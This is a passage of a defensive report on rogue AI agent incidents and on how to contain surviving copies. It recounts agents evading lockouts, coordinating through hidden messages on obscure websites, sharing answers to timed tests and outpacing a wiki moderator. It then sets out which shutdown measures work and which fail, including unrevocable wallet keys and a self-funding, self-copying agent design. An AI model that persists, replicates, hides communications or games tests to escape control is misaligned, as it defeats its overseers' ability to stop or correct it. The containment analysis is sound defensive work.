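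Agents that OpenAI launched later found the messages and continued the work. One arrived about ten hours after the first message, received a file of research from the agent that had started the board, and later directed hundreds of others. More agents joined from groups launched on 10 and 11 July. Many runs ended early on 12 July, but the messages stayed in the package store, where investigators could read them weeks later.

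After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own systems, according to ITWeb, and continued until OpenAI began to shut down the runs on 19 July. OpenAI could do that because it controlled the models and the computers. No company has equivalent control over an agent that runs on downloaded weights.

The second incident was on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had been almost inactive for years. From May 2026, AI agents used it to exchange answers to timed test questions. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports 15,000 to 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own. The researchers who found the posts believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

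The wiki's moderator tried to clean it up by hand. For five days, he deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. At those rates, the wiki gained about 1,500 pages during the cleanup. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links, and he restored it nine times. Some agents adapted their posts to how he deleted pages.

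The posts stopped on 22 June. Outside researchers discovered them in late August and, according to TechSpot, reconstructed around 18,000. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the moderator had already deleted much of the material. Pages that look deleted to a visitor may therefore still be recoverable.

There were also other sites besides the wiki. Within hours of the first report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it search the web for similar names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that his group of volunteers traced likely messages to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are small, and many lack independent confirmation. The original researchers added ten sites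 to their own report. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of those researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period they had first described.

None of this text could start an agent by itself, since it came without a scaffold, model or credentials. But an agent that wakes with web access could read it and learn methods or results that its own files no longer contain. This risk is hypothetical for an open-weight agent, but it gives investigators a reason to check the websites, shared folders and message boards the agent could write to, as well as the disks it ran on. They should save a copy of what they find before deleting it, because it may be the best record of what the agent did.

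### Measures that work without finding the files

The chance of deleting every copy falls as the number of copies rises. Revoking a credential avoids this problem because the service that issued it then rejects it from every copy. If a secretary cancels her agent's calendar token, the token stops working for all of an intruder's copies of the agent, whether there are three or 3,000.

The owner first has to know which credentials to cancel. One recovered package can provide the list, since copies of the same agent probably hold the same keys. Without a package, it is safest to assume that the agent had every key on the machine. The owner should also look for keys and accounts that the agent created for itself, and for sessions that are still signed in, because changing a password does not always end them. Waiting for leaked keys to expire is a poor plan because they can keep working for years.

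Preparation makes cleanup much faster. ITWeb suggests that companies keep records of which agents can make payments and which hold credentials that will outlast the employee who created them. With such a list, an administrator could cancel the keys on the day of the incident.

Revoking keys limits what the copies can do from then on. It doesn't recover data they have already taken, and a copy that runs its own model can keep running without a key. The four main routes to shutting down the copies themselves are hosting companies, model providers, the agent's funds and flaws in its software.

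A hosting company can switch off a rented server as soon as it knows which one the agent is using. In the Emotet case, the FBI notified more than 20 US hosting providers about compromised addresses, and its staff abroad alerted authorities in more than 50 countries. This approach is less effective against an operator who keeps replacing servers. After Emotet returned, each of its main control servers was active for an average of 29 days, yet the number in use kept growing. A system that spreads its computing across many volunteers' machines would be even harder to shut down, because no single company could switch it off.

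A model provider can close the agent's account. This stops an agent that depends on one closed model, but an open-weight agent can move to another endpoint or its own hardware. If the agent has been using a stranger's unprotected server, the owner can lock it out by adding a password. After either measure, the agent can't act again until it finds another source of computing.

Cutting off money works more slowly. A bank can block a card quickly, but a server already paid for keeps running until the balance is gone. Cryptocurrency is harder to block, though police can sometimes seize it. When the United States and six other countries took down the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, they seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Cutting off money does little to an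 agent that uses free hosting or other people's computers, and a dormant copy on an ordinary disk costs nothing to keep.

The last route is to use a security flaw in the scaffold to disable it. The developers of popular scaffolds fix flaws quickly, so this is unreliable against an agent with current software. But a package dormant for two years may wake with two-year-old software that still has all its known flaws. Using a flaw to enter someone else's computer is normally illegal without a warrant or the owner's permission, even to remove an agent.

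Repairing the original entry point protects against copies that nobody has found. If the intruder entered the secretary's desktop through an outdated program, updating that program closes the route to the intruder and every surviving copy. Making such repairs on many machines also slows regrowth. If the population takes four weeks to double instead of one, a single survivor needs about 27 weeks to reach 100 copies, which gives defenders time for several more searches. Other ways in can still allow a return, as when Emotet came back through TrickBot.

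No single organisation can do all of this. The secretary can cancel her own token, but only the hosting company can close the intruder's account, and only other owners can repair their machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that once agents operate on the open internet, controls move beyond the deploying organisation's reach and depend increasingly on shared infrastructure and collective action.

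### Keys that no issuer can revoke

Revocation works because a service checks each key and can stop accepting it. Some cryptographic keys have no issuer. For example, anyone can generate the private key for a cryptocurrency wallet, which is typically 32 bytes long. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature from that key, and no administrator can cancel it. A copy of the agent that wakes after ten years could still spend whatever is in the wallet.

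ITWeb connects this to a proposal by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, who describe a "self-sovereign" agent that would earn money, hold it in a wallet whose keys it controls, buy its own computing and copy itself to survive. ITWeb argues that each of these four parts is already available. Their availability doesn't show that anyone has combined them into an agent that can support itself for long. The agents in the Hugging Face incident earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing.

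Keys for logging in to servers also often lack a central issuer. The agent holds a private key, and each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts. An owner can delete the agent's public key from that list, but has to do so on every server that has it, so the cleanup again depends on finding every copy, this time of the public key.

Agents can use similar keys to sign messages. ITWeb reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident began signing theirs after some of them impersonated others. A surviving copy could use its old signing key to prove to other agents that its messages came from the same source as before. No issuer could prevent this, but the recipients could be set to reject the key.

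Other parties can still sometimes limit how the agent uses the funds in its wallet. The agent may need an exchange to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the exchange can refuse. The issuers of some digital tokens can also freeze those held at a particular address, though they cannot cancel the wallet's key.

Finding a single copy can also help. If the package contains the wallet's only key in readable form, investigators with legal authority can use that key to move the money out of reach of the other copies. Any later payment into the wallet would go to whoever moved it first.
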